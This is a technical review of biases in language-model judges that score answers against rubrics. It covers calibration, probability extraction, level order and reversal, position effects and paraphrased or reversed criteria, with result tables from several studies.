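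They compared their method with uncorrected means and with two older corrections. Contextual calibration gives the judge an empty input such as "N/A" and treats the scores it tends to give there as its bias. Distribution calibration adjusts the judge's scores towards the distribution of human scores. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human scores, averaged over the five judges.

| Task | Uncorrected mean | Random numbers | Random numbers with task instructions | Contextual calibration | Distribution calibration |
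|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 | 0.127 |
| Coherence | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.322 |
| Similarity | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Relatedness | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 | 0.558 |

With the task instructions included, random numbers gave the best results for coherence and similarity, but contextual calibration did better on the other two tasks. The abstract's claim of outperforming the earlier methods omits this exception.

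More than four fifths of the average gain on similarity came from one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose from 0.075 to 0.470. The other four judges gained about 0.02 on average. Before the correction, Llama's average squared error was 9.12, while a judge that answered 2.5 every time would have an error of at most 6.25. The correction reduced Llama's error to 2.25. This is a useful improvement for a judge that was barely working, but it is weak evidence of how much a sound judge would gain. The coherence result is more convincing because four of the five judges improved, by between 0.026 and 0.072.

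The idea behind the correction fails on the helpfulness task. People gave 4, the top score, more often than any other, but four of the five judges mostly gave a 3. These judges did not favor 3 when they picked random numbers, so a general preference for that number doesn't explain their scores. The correction therefore treated 3 as underused and raised its probability further. Asato and colleagues attribute the judges' 3s to the models' limited ability. Another possible cause is the rubric, which reserved a 4 for answers that "perfectly and comprehensively" address the request.

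With no task instructions, Llama and Prometheus favored the highest number, Gemma favored both ends, and Qwen and Mistral favored 1. These preferences changed when the score range changed and again when the task instructions came first, so an evaluator can't measure a judge's habits once and reuse the result for every rubric.

The method also still needs some human grading, because Asato and colleagues chose the strength λ using answers with human scores. When they let λ go up to 10 instead of 1, the average correlation for coherence in the version with task instructions fell from 0.380 to 0.314, because the value that worked best on the tuning data worked less well on the test data. The logarithm may contribute to this problem. The method raises any random-number probability below one in a trillion to one in a trillion. On a 5-level scale, a score at this minimum would have its weight multiplied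 by about 13 at λ = 0.1 and by 200 billion at λ = 1.

Asato and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only short prompts, without worked examples or reasoning, and that larger models might behave differently. They also suggest setting λ separately for each answer, because the uncorrected judges already scored some answers accurately. They tested models from 2024, so their results don't show how much a current frontier judge would need this correction.

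### Flatter scores and better scores

Sato and colleagues had already tried two other ways to reduce clustering in January 2026, on the English-to-German translations and English grammar corrections from their work on tuning. The simpler one was to raise the temperature, which spreads the draws over more numbers. They tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, averaging ten draws per item. Clustering fell as the temperature rose, especially for the judges that clustered most, but accuracy peaked at 1.0 for Gemma and at 0.7 for the other three. A higher temperature flattens the distribution by adding randomness to every score, without adding information about the translations.

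The other method was distribution calibration. Sato and colleagues drew 1,000 scores to estimate *p*(*y*), how often the judge gives each score overall. They fitted a smooth curve to human scores to get *q*(*y*), how often the judge should give each score. Each of the ten scores drawn for an item gets a weight proportional to *q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*), and the final score is the weighted average.

Suppose a judge gives an 8 in 80% of cases and a 7 in 10%, while people give each of these scores in 20% of cases. Each 8 gets a weight of 0.25 and each 7 a weight of 2. If an item's ten draws are nine 8s and one 7, the plain average is 7.9 and the calibrated average is about 7.53, because the single 7 counts almost as much as the nine 8s together. This helps if the judge gives a 7 only when the answer has a flaw, but if the 7 was random, calibration magnifies the error.

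The results fit that description. In the table, the value before calibration is on the left of each arrow, and accuracy is the Pearson correlation with human scores.

| Judge | Translation kurtosis | Translation accuracy | Grammar kurtosis | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 128.17 → 47.93 | 0.081 → 0.076 | 1.03 → 2.09 | 0.428 → 0.430 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.92 → 3.39 | 0.198 → 0.147 | 8.49 → 0.11 | 0.250 → 0.297 |
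| Llama 3 8B | 21.05 → 11.89 | 0.347 → 0.380 | 3.51 → 0.99 | 0.180 → 0.021 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 4.21 → 2.70 | 0.375 → 0.377 | 2.20 → 8.16 | 0.369 → 0.353 |

After calibration, kurtosis fell in six of the eight cases, but accuracy rose by more than 0.01 in only two. In the clearest contrast, calibration removed most of the clustering from both Mistral's and Llama's scores on the grammar corrections, but Mistral's accuracy rose from 0.250 to 0.297 while Llama's fell nearly to zero. An evaluator who checked only the spread of the scores would have missed Llama's loss of accuracy.

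Calibration also pulls the judge's scores towards a distribution that suits one set of answers. If the human scores come from last year's system and this year's is much better, *q*(*y*) will pull the new scores down. Measuring the judge with random numbers or empty inputs avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on how good the answers are.

### Getting at the probabilities

All of these methods depend on estimates of the judge's probabilities. Some providers don't reveal these probabilities, and others reveal them only for the most likely tokens. Wang and colleagues worked with the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so on a 100-point scale they could see at most 20 of the possible scores. The missing scores matter little if the visible ones hold nearly all the probability, but if the judge spreads its probability widely, the mean of the visible scores can be misleading.

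Some of the visible tokens may not be scores. For example, the judge may put 10% of the probability on a word or punctuation mark. If the software leaves out that 10% and doesn't rescale the rest, answer A's score falls from 7.9 to 7.1, although the relative probabilities of the numbers are unchanged. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for normalizing the probabilities first.

Sato and colleagues used repeated draws because they don't require access to the model's probabilities. But repeated draws cost more and are less exact. With ten draws, the average score for answer A would typically be off by about 0.17 points.

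Temperature causes a less obvious error. At a temperature of 0.2, the software raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results, so small probabilities almost vanish. Answers A and B would then have means of 8.00 and 8.06, eliminating most of the 0.4-point gap between them. The judgment-distribution researchers read their probabilities at a temperature of 1. Asato and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2 throughout, and their formulas don't show whether this affected the probabilities they averaged.

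Scores longer than one token take more work to read. Some models have a single token for 85, while others write an 8 and then a 5. For the second kind, the probability of an 85 is the probability of the 8 multiplied by the probability that a 5 follows it. Software that reads only the first digit can't distinguish an 8 from an 85, or a 1 from a 100. To get the whole distribution, it has to continue from each likely first digit and read the probabilities again. Decimals have the same problem. Scales with single-digit scores avoid it, and Asato and colleagues used only such scales.

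A written explanation before the score causes a different problem. If *r* is one of the explanations the judge might write, its overall probability of giving the score *y* is

$$p(y)=\sum_{r}p(r)\,p(y\mid r)$$

The score probabilities after a single explanation give only *p*(*y* | *r*), the distribution of the score *y* given that explanation *r*. Suppose the judge notices a factual error in half of its runs, and gives a 5 when it notices the error and an 8 when it doesn't. After any one explanation, nearly all the probability will be on just one of those scores. To estimate the overall mean of 6.5, the evaluator has to average over several explanations.

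*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that having GPT-4o write an explanation before scoring reduced the standard deviation of its score distribution on RewardBench from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the 9-level scale. Leaving out the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean score by 6.6 to 10.6 percentage points for the three small models but by only 0.6 for GPT-4o, and on MT-Bench GPT-4o was slightly more accurate with an explanation. The paper used one explanation per answer, generated by always taking the model's most likely next token, so averaging over several explanations might still be more accurate than using one or none.

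The problem could be greater for models trained to reason at length before every reply. Wang and colleagues tested one, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Its whole-number scores conflicted with its comparisons on 58.75% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, and TrustJudge lowered this only to 49.28%. They suspect that training on mathematics had damaged the model's ability to judge. They didn't test whether its long reasoning had also narrowed the score distributions, though averaging its scores over several runs could have shown this.

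## Order, labels and direction of the rubric's levels

In an ordinary five-level rubric, each level has a description, a number and a place in the list. Only the description defines how good an answer has to be. An experimenter can list the levels from 5 down to 1, call them A to E, or make 1 the best score and 5 the worst, without changing what any level means. A judge that follows the descriptions should choose the same level each time, apart from the usual variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

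### New orders and new labels

In 2025, Li, Dou and colleagues changed the order and labels of the rubric's levels in prompts for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 32B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral Small 24B. Their normal prompt listed the levels from 1 to 5. The altered prompts listed them in descending or random order, or kept the order and used letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v) as labels. The researchers also varied the score of a reference answer, which affected the judges' scores more than order or labels did.

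The answers came from four benchmarks. BiGGen Bench supplied 2,780 answers, with a rubric written for each task, and FLASK supplied 2,001. Both benchmarks include human scores. MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench supplied 320 each, and for those answers the researchers used GPT-4.1's scores as the standard.

Reordering the rubric's levels changed between 20% and 28% of GPT-4o's scores. On BiGGen Bench, listing the levels in descending order changed 28.6% of Qwen3 32B's scores and 46.2% of Qwen3 8B's. Qwen3 8B's mean absolute deviation was 0.53 points, so the scores that changed moved by 1.15 points on average, and at least 85% of them moved by exactly one level.

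Accuracy changed much less. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench.

| Judge | Ascending digits | Descending digits | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.567 | 0.584 | 0.595 | 0.563 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.518 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.505 | 0.510 | 0.511 |
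| Qwen3 8B | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.483 | 0.484 | 0.481 |

Descending order raised the correlation for all five judges here, but on FLASK it did so for only three, with an average gain of 0.002. Random order lowered the correlation in seven of the ten combinations of judge and human-scored benchmark, although GPT-4o did better with it on both benchmarks. Letter grades helped in five of the ten. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend breaking with convention by using descending order or letter grades. Their results give some support to descending order. Letter grades seem about as likely to hurt as to help for every judge except DeepSeek-V3, which improved with them on all four benchmarks.

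The flip rates are harder to interpret because the researchers never ran the same prompt twice to see how many scores would have changed anyway. For every judge except Qwen3 8B, the new orders and labels had little effect on how often it used each score, so the increases and decreases in individual scores must have roughly canceled out. Random variation would produce the same pattern.

The researchers set the temperature to 0, but the missing baseline may still matter because judges don't always repeat their scores at that setting. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, seven judges running at a temperature of 0 gave the same score twice on 64.3% to 97.7% of answers, depending on the judge and benchmark. The judges wrote out their reasoning before each score, so a small difference early in the text could change the result. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), earlier tests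 found that judges repeat more than 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of 0, which would make the missing baseline unimportant.

GPT-4o-mini, the closest of those judges to GPT-4o, changed about 6% of its BiGGen Bench scores when the same prompt was run again. If GPT-4o is about as consistent, most of its 20% to 28% of changed scores are due to order. The comparison between Qwen3 8B and the larger judges is less certain, since a small model may also vary more from run to run.

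### Turning the scale upside down

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, from November 2026, measures this variation and subtracts it. Its judges scored each answer twice with a normal prompt, in which 5 means excellent, and once with a reversed prompt, in which 1 means excellent. If *s* is the reversed score, the score on the normal scale is

$$\tilde{s}=s_{\min}+s_{\max}-s$$

On a 1-to-5 scale, this is 6 − *s*, so a reversed score of 2 counts as a 4. Let *A*<sub>repeat</sub> be the share of answers that get the same score in both normal runs, and *A*<sub>reverse</sub> the share that get the same score in a normal run and in the reversed run after conversion. The reversal deficit is

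$$\Delta=A_{\text{repeat}}-A_{\text{reverse}}$$

On SummEval, reversal lowered Gemma 4 31B's agreement with its own scores more than GPT-5.4's, although *A*<sub>reverse</sub> was similar for the two models (0.808 for Gemma and 0.819 for GPT-5.4). Without reversal, Gemma repeated its own scores on 97.7% of items and GPT-5.4 on only 86.2%. The deficit is therefore 0.977 − 0.808 = 0.169 for Gemma and about 0.04 for GPT-5.4. Most of GPT-5.4's disagreement was variation that it also showed without reversal.

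| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
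| GPT-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

Of the 35 deficits, 30 exceed 0.02, the size the researchers treat as meaningful in practice, and 25 of those 30 have 95% intervals entirely above zero. The MT-Bench values are not comparable with the others, because exact agreement is harder to reach on its 10-point scale. The results for the four open models are the most reliable, because those models ran on the full benchmarks.

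A larger model is not necessarily less affected. Qwen3.5 122B had a larger deficit than Qwen3.5 27B on four of the five benchmarks. Li, Dou and colleagues recommended larger judges because their flip rates were lower. Without a repeat baseline, though, a low flip rate may only mean that the larger judge varies less from run to run.

The deficit also depended on what the judge was assessing. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which they can check against the source article, and their largest on coherence or relevance. The researchers hypothesize that judges depend more on the numbers when they have to form their own standard, but this doesn't fit all the results. Safety had the second-largest average deficit among the capabilities in BiGGen Bench, even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

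Reversing the direction mostly preserved the rankings of whole systems. In two of the 35 cases, GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench and gpt-oss-120B on RewardBench, the two directions gave exactly opposite rankings, although two runs in the normal direction gave identical ones. Such a result means less when few systems are ranked, since one swap reverses a ranking of two. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o-mini's rankings from the two directions had a Kendall correlation of only 0.286. That benchmark compares four systems, so a single swap of neighbors lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.667.

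Subtracting one repeat rate doesn't perfectly separate bias from noise. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 3 or a 4 with equal probability in the normal direction. In the reversed direction, after conversion, it gives a 3 in 20% of runs and a 4 in 80%. Two normal runs match half the time, and so do a normal and a reversed run (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5). The deficit is therefore zero, although reversal raised the average score from 3.5 to 3.8.

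Repeating the reversed prompt as well solves this problem. If *p<sub>k</sub>* and *q<sub>k</sub>* are the probabilities of the score *k* in the two directions and the runs are independent, the average of the two repeat rates minus the agreement across directions is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2+\sum_k q_k^2\right)-\sum_k p_kq_k=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2$$

This is zero only when both directions give the same score distribution, and it equals 0.09 in the example. The researchers report this version for only one case, GPT-4o-mini on 1,413 SummEval scores. Its repeat agreement was 90.2% in the normal direction and 86.6% in the reversed one, but agreement across directions was 65.0%. The deficit was 23.4 percentage points instead of 25.2, so the choice of baseline made little difference in this case.

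### A preference for first or last place

A judge may also prefer a level because of its place in the list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, first released in February 2026, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues treat rubric scoring as a multiple-choice question with the score levels as options. They tested six open judges on MT-Bench, Vicuna Bench, SummEval and HANNA, a collection of short stories with human ratings on six criteria.

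The experiment used ten orders of the five levels to separate a preference for a position from a preference for a score. Five orders start at different points and count up, such as 1-2-3-4-5 and 2-3-4-5-1, and the other five count down in the same way. Each level appears in each position exactly twice, so a judge that always gives an answer the same score will choose each position in 20% of its runs. If a judge chooses some positions more often than others, that is a sign that position affects its scores.

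| Judge | First place, HANNA | Last place, HANNA | First place, SummEval | Last place, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 26.4% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17.4% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.3% | 24.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.9% | 29.3% | 11.5% | 31.4% |

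Models differ in which position they prefer. gpt-oss-20B favored the first position, Gemma 3 27B strongly favored the last, and gpt-oss-120B had almost no preference. A preference for the last position raises scores when the levels are listed in ascending order and lowers them when the order is descending. An order can therefore work well for one judge but not for another, which may be why Li, Dou and colleagues got mixed results.

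Xu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which the probability of choosing level *l*, in place *s*, for answer *i* is proportional to

$$e^{\gamma_{il}+\beta_l+\alpha_s}$$

Here γ describes how well the level fits the answer, β is the judge's general tendency to choose that level, and α is the effect of the level's position in the rubric. The standard deviation of α across the five positions was 0.72 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.15 for gpt-oss-120B. All else being equal, moving a level to a position where α is one standard deviation higher roughly doubles its odds of being chosen by Gemma 3 27B (*e*<sup>0.72</sup> ≈ 2.1) and raises them by 16% for gpt-oss-120B.

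Changing the wording hardly helped. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options reduced the average standard deviation of α by only 1%, and having them check the options step by step reduced it by 8%. Writing the levels as continuous prose increased it by 21%, so the list format isn't the cause of the variation. Of the five changes, including two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, helped most, reducing the deviation by a third.

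The preference was usually weakest with three or five levels. The researchers measured its strength with Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (the strongest possible). For Gemma 3 27B, *V* was 0.172 with two levels, 0.066 with three, 0.114 with five and 0.220 with nine. The nine-level value comes only from HANNA and SummEval. The published statistics for those two benchmarks give a five-level value of about 0.147, so *V* rose by about half between five and nine levels. The researchers say it roughly doubled, but their five-level value also includes benchmarks where the preference was weaker.

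### The order of the criteria

When a prompt asks for several scores at once, such as coherence, relevance and fluency, the order of the criteria also matters. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria on the HANNA and SummEval benchmarks and found that a criterion's score depended on its position in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The difference between the positions where a criterion scored highest and lowest averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a 5-point scale, depending on the judge and benchmark, and reached 0.80 points for Qwen3.5 9B on SummEval.

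These prompts included only short descriptions of the criteria and called for scores without explanations, so fuller prompts might produce different scores. But the result fits the earlier finding by Stureborg and colleagues that scores within a reply influence later scores in that reply.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to grade each criterion in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main tests to prevent halo effects, in which a rater's opinion of one quality affects its opinion of the others. On HANNA, separate grading takes six calls per story, compared with twelve for rotating the criteria through all of the researchers' balanced orders.

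### Averaging over orders

If one order pushes scores up and another pushes them down, averaging over several orders should reduce the error. Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders of the levels with ten runs of the normal order, so both methods used ten calls per answer. The balanced orders raised the Pearson correlation with human scores by 0.038 on average. Across the twelve combinations of judge and human-scored benchmark, the change ranged from −0.009 to +0.083, and eight of the increases were statistically significant.

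An evaluator can get most of the gain from ten balanced orders by using fewer. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain and five gave 87%, compared with 8% for running the normal order ten times. The orders don't need to be balanced either, since ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones.

That last figure also shows a weakness in the comparison. At a temperature of 0, repeated runs of one prompt are nearly identical, so averaging them neither reduces random error nor separates answers that tie. Averaging over different orders does both, even if the judge has no preference for any place, so some of the gain may come from averaging itself. A fairer comparison would repeat the normal order at a higher temperature. For Qwen3.5 9B, raising the temperature increased the correlation on HANNA from 0.22 to 0.31 without weakening the preference for place, though the other five judges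 gained little.

The order of the levels can also change which answer scores highest. With four candidate answers per prompt, the top candidate under ten balanced orders differed from the top candidate under the normal order on 15% to 41% of prompts, or 27% on average. Even for gpt-oss-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any position, the top candidate differed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

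Tie-breaking may explain some of these changes. If two summaries both get a 4 under the normal order, the software has to pick one, and averages of 4.1 and 3.9 could reverse that choice without contradicting the original scores. An arbitrary winner is still a problem for developers who train a model on the winning answers, whether it comes from a tie or from the order of the levels.

### Averaging over both directions

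*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* proposes calling the judge twice, once with the normal scale and once with the scale reversed, then converting the reversed score back and averaging the two. Compared with a single normal run, this raised the Kendall correlation with human scores in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, by 0.003 to 0.040. On the three benchmarks where one answer is known to be better, it raised accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations. The four open judges gained 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points on RewardBench.

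Using both directions takes two runs, so comparing it with a single run is unfair. The paper's appendix compares one run in each direction with two normal runs and with two reversed runs, for the four open judges on all five benchmarks. Mixing directions was significantly better than two normal runs in four of the 20 cases and significantly worse in two. It was never significantly different from two reversed runs.

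On SummEval, mixing directions raised Gemma's correlation by 0.015 compared with one normal run but lowered it by 0.0065 compared with two. Gemma's normal runs matched on 97.7% of items, so adding a second one can hardly explain the difference. The researchers warn that the two analyses select answers and treat ties differently, which is probably the reason. The apparent gains on human-scored benchmarks may therefore come largely from the treatment of ties.

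Averaging the two directions can also be expected to correct the bias only partly. Suppose a judge pulls every number it gives 40% of the way towards 4. An answer that deserves a 3 averages 3.4 in the normal direction. In the reversed direction, the right number is still 3, so the judge again averages 3.4, which converts to 2.6. The mean of the two directions is 3, the score this answer deserves.

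An answer that deserves a 5 gets an average of 4.6 on the normal scale. On the reversed scale it should get a 1, but the habit raises this to 2.2, which converts to 3.8. The mean of the two scores is 4.2, further from 5 than the normal score. Averaging over both directions removes the tilt towards high scores, but it leaves the scores squeezed into the range from 1.8 to 4.2. The ranking is still correct, so this doesn't affect an evaluator who only ranks answers, but it may affect one who applies a pass mark.

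### A habit with numbers or an unfamiliar scale

A reversal deficit may not be entirely due to a habit with numbers. A scale on which 1 is excellent is less familiar, so a judge may apply it less well. In that case, the deficit would be a poor guide to the quality of the judge's ordinary scores.

Language models have trouble with unusual definitions. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 logic and circuit problems that redefine familiar operators, and describes how models revert to the usual meanings. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models saw example film reviews with the positive and negative labels swapped. Their own labels then matched the swapped ones about 52% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. An explicit instruction can work better. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*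 (2026) told a model that "letter" means "mouse", and the probability that the model would end "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter" rose from 0% to 59%.

Reversing the scale did not consistently make the judges' scores less accurate, which suggests that the reversed scale was not simply harder to use. Subtracting one comparison in the appendix to *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* from the other gives the accuracy of two reversed runs relative to two normal ones. The reversed runs were more accurate in ten of the 20 cases and less accurate in the other ten. The largest drops were 0.75 percentage points in accuracy and 0.009 in Kendall correlation. Gemma had the largest deficits of the four open judges, yet reversal raised its accuracy on all three benchmarks that measure accuracy, including by 2.65 points on RewardBench.

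So difficulty is unlikely to be the main cause for these four judges. The comparison did not include GPT-4o-mini, which had the largest deficit of all seven judges on three benchmarks. Its reversed scores were nearly as repeatable as its normal ones, which is evidence against random confusion, but it could still have misapplied the reversed scale in the same way each time.

Unusual numbers can also shift scores, even when the scale isn't reversed. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (November 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen scales and converted the results to a 0-to-100 range. Compared with a 0-to-5 scale, a 0-to-10 scale moved 9.6% of scores by more than ten points. An odd but wide scale, from −3.7 to 8.9, moved 14.6% of scores that far, and a narrow one, from 0.74 to 1.48, moved 24.0%. Unfamiliar endpoints alone therefore had a modest effect,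 and narrowing the range had a larger one.

A preference for certain places in the list of levels is another possible explanation, but it is unlikely to account for Gemma's larger deficits. To counter position bias, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) keeps the numbers on a survey scale and reverses their labels, much as a reversal test does. In the reversal tests, only the BiGGen Bench prompt describes every level, and Gemma's deficit was smallest there. The other four prompts describe only the two ends of the scale, so they contain no list of levels in which a judge could favor a place.

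The prompt for MT-Bench's 10-point scale doesn't describe what each score means. A judge can draw on the common use of "7 out of 10" for something fairly good, but the matching reversed score, a 4 on a scale where 1 is best, has no such everyday meaning. Reversal may therefore remove information that the judge was using legitimately. This could partly explain the large deficits on MT-Bench, although GPT-4o-mini had a deficit of 0.242 on BiGGen Bench even with every level described.

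Personality questionnaires can be used to test for response habits without an unfamiliar scale. They keep the answer options the same but reverse the meaning of some statements, so that agreement indicates more of a trait on some items and less on others. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares the two kinds of item in 56 models and attributes much of the models' apparent consistency to response bias. To check whether negation made the reversed statements harder to understand, the researchers left out statements with negation, which changed the correlations between the two kinds of item by only −0.03 to +0.08.

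Researchers could run a similar check on judges using scores they have already collected. If a judge reverts to treating 5 as the best score, answers that normally get 5 will have a converted score of 1, and 4s will become 2s, but 3s will stay the same. If the judge tends to give 4s regardless of what the answers deserve, its converted scores will cluster around 2. A table of normal scores against converted ones would show which pattern is more common. The published agreement rates can't show this because they count only whether two scores match.

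## Whether the judge follows what the rubric says

Reordering or relabeling a rubric's levels, or rewording its criteria, doesn't change its meaning, so a judge that follows the rubric should give the same scores. The scores should change if an experimenter changes the meaning of the criteria.

### The same criteria in other words

Hong and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge with three versions of each rubric: the original, one with the criteria in reverse order and one with the criteria reworded. The judge scored school essays (ASAP 2.0), essays by learners of English (DREsS), summaries (SummHF) and short texts generated from structured data (WebNLG).

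They compared their checklist system, RULERS, with four simpler methods. The plainest gives the judge the raw rubric and asks for one overall score. To measure agreement with human scores, they used quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

$$\mathrm{QWK}=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{(i-j)^2}{(U-L)^2}$$

Here *O<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of answers that get an *i* from one rater and a *j* from the other, *E<sub>ij</sub>* is the share expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated, and *L* and *U* are the ends of the scale. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the weights are squared, a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one level.

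RULERS's agreement with the human scores stayed fairly stable across the three versions. A method that scores each trait separately and then adjusts the results was also relatively steady. Methods that depend more directly on the raw rubric tended to shift more when its wording or order changed. The differences were smaller on WebNLG, which has a short and simple rubric.

Many individual scores can change while QWK barely changes, as happened when Li, Dou and colleagues reordered the levels, so a paraphrase test should also report the flip rate.

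RULERS gets its stability partly from using one fixed checklist for every answer. The software saves the checklist in a file with a hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. An absent item counts as 0, a partly present one as 1 and a clearly present one as 2. If a trait has *m* items with marks *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d<sub>m</sub>*, the software computes

$$\mu=\frac{d_1+\dots+d_m}{2m}$$

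and converts this share to the trait's scale. For the bread question, suppose the checklist asks whether the answer mentions yeast feeding on sugar, a gas, carbon dioxide by name, and gluten. Answer A gets 2, 2, 0 and 0, so μ is 0.5, which is a 3 on a 1-to-5 scale. Answer B names carbon dioxide, so its μ is 0.75 and it gets a 4.

The fixed file prevents the judge from interpreting the rubric differently for each answer, but two wordings of the rubric could still produce different results. Hong and colleagues don't assume that the language model would write the same checklist twice. If a paraphrase led the model to leave out the carbon dioxide item, A and B would both have a μ of 0.67 and get a 4.

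The final calibration in RULERS, fitted to 200 human-scored answers, could also explain some of the stability. If the researchers refitted it for each version of the rubric, it would cancel the effect of any wording that made the judge harsher or more lenient on all answers. The simpler methods were not calibrated in the paraphrase test, but Hong and colleagues calibrated those methods in a separate test on the original rubrics. The table gives the QWK for GPT-4o-mini.

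| Task | One score from the raw rubric | The same, calibrated | RULERS without the fixed checklist | Full RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.677 | 0.708 |
| DREsS | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.506 | 0.529 |
| SummHF | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.341 | 0.398 |
| WebNLG | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.548 | 0.614 |

Calibration alone closed between a third and just over half of the gap between the plain method and RULERS. Removing the fixed checklist lowered agreement on all four tasks, but none of the drops was large compared with its standard error. The checklist probably helps, but a paraphrase test with the same calibration for every method would show more clearly how the checklist affects stability.

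### Criteria turned into their opposites

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tested the opposite failure in September 2026. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by clinicians. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether a reply met a criterion.

They began by training small text classifiers to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. The classifiers' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on met and unmet criteria, was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable this way, because a criterion that requires a specific drug and starting dose is harder to meet than one that requires general advice. The result therefore doesn't prove that the judge ignored the replies.

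To rule out this explanation, the researchers kept the conversation and the reply fixed and reversed the criterion. They sampled 1,000 conversations, with replies from Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had Mistral-7B write the reversed criteria. An exact reversal should always change the verdict, but the verdict changed for only 16.8% of Gemma's replies and 32.2% of Llama's.

For comparison with the published counts, the "unrelated" columns in the table show the counts expected from a judge that passed replies as often as Qwen did but whose two verdicts were independent of each other.

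| Verdicts on the two criteria | Gemma, observed | Gemma, unrelated | Llama, observed | Llama, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One met, the other not | 168 | 170 | 322 | 327 |
| Neither met | 824 | 823 | 646 | 644 |
| Both met | 8 | 7 | 31 | 29 |

The match is very close. Passing a reply on one criterion made the judge no less likely to pass it on the opposite one.

Errors in the reversed criteria could still explain much of the low flip rate. Mistral-7B is a small, old model, and opposites are easy to get wrong. For example, if the original criterion is "advises the patient to go to an emergency department" and the reversed one is "advises the patient to stay at home", a reply that mentions neither fails both, and a judge is right to mark both as unmet. Only an exact negation, such as "does not advise the patient to go to an emergency department", guarantees that a reply meets one criterion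 and fails the other.

The results fit this problem well, because 99% of the unchanged verdicts for Gemma and 95% of those for Llama were "not met" both times. But the problem could explain all the unchanged verdicts only if the reversal left such a gap for 82% of Gemma's replies and 65% of Llama's. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand but give no error count. They would probably have noticed if most reversals had kept the original meaning, but they could easily have accepted "stay at home" as a reversal.

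The replies that met both criteria are harder to explain this way, because a reply cannot advise a patient both to go to hospital and to stay at home. If a criterion is properly reversed, in either way, an accurate judge would never pass a reply on both versions. Qwen passed both about as often as chance predicts, although there were only 39 such cases. Some of them may come from reversals that kept the original meaning.

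A companion test varied the replies instead of reversing the criteria. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B was used to write one reply meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge marked the criterion as met for 59% of the replies meant to meet it and 40% of those meant to violate it. It got both verdicts right in 186 pairs and both wrong in 88. This is only slightly better than guessing, though some replies may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

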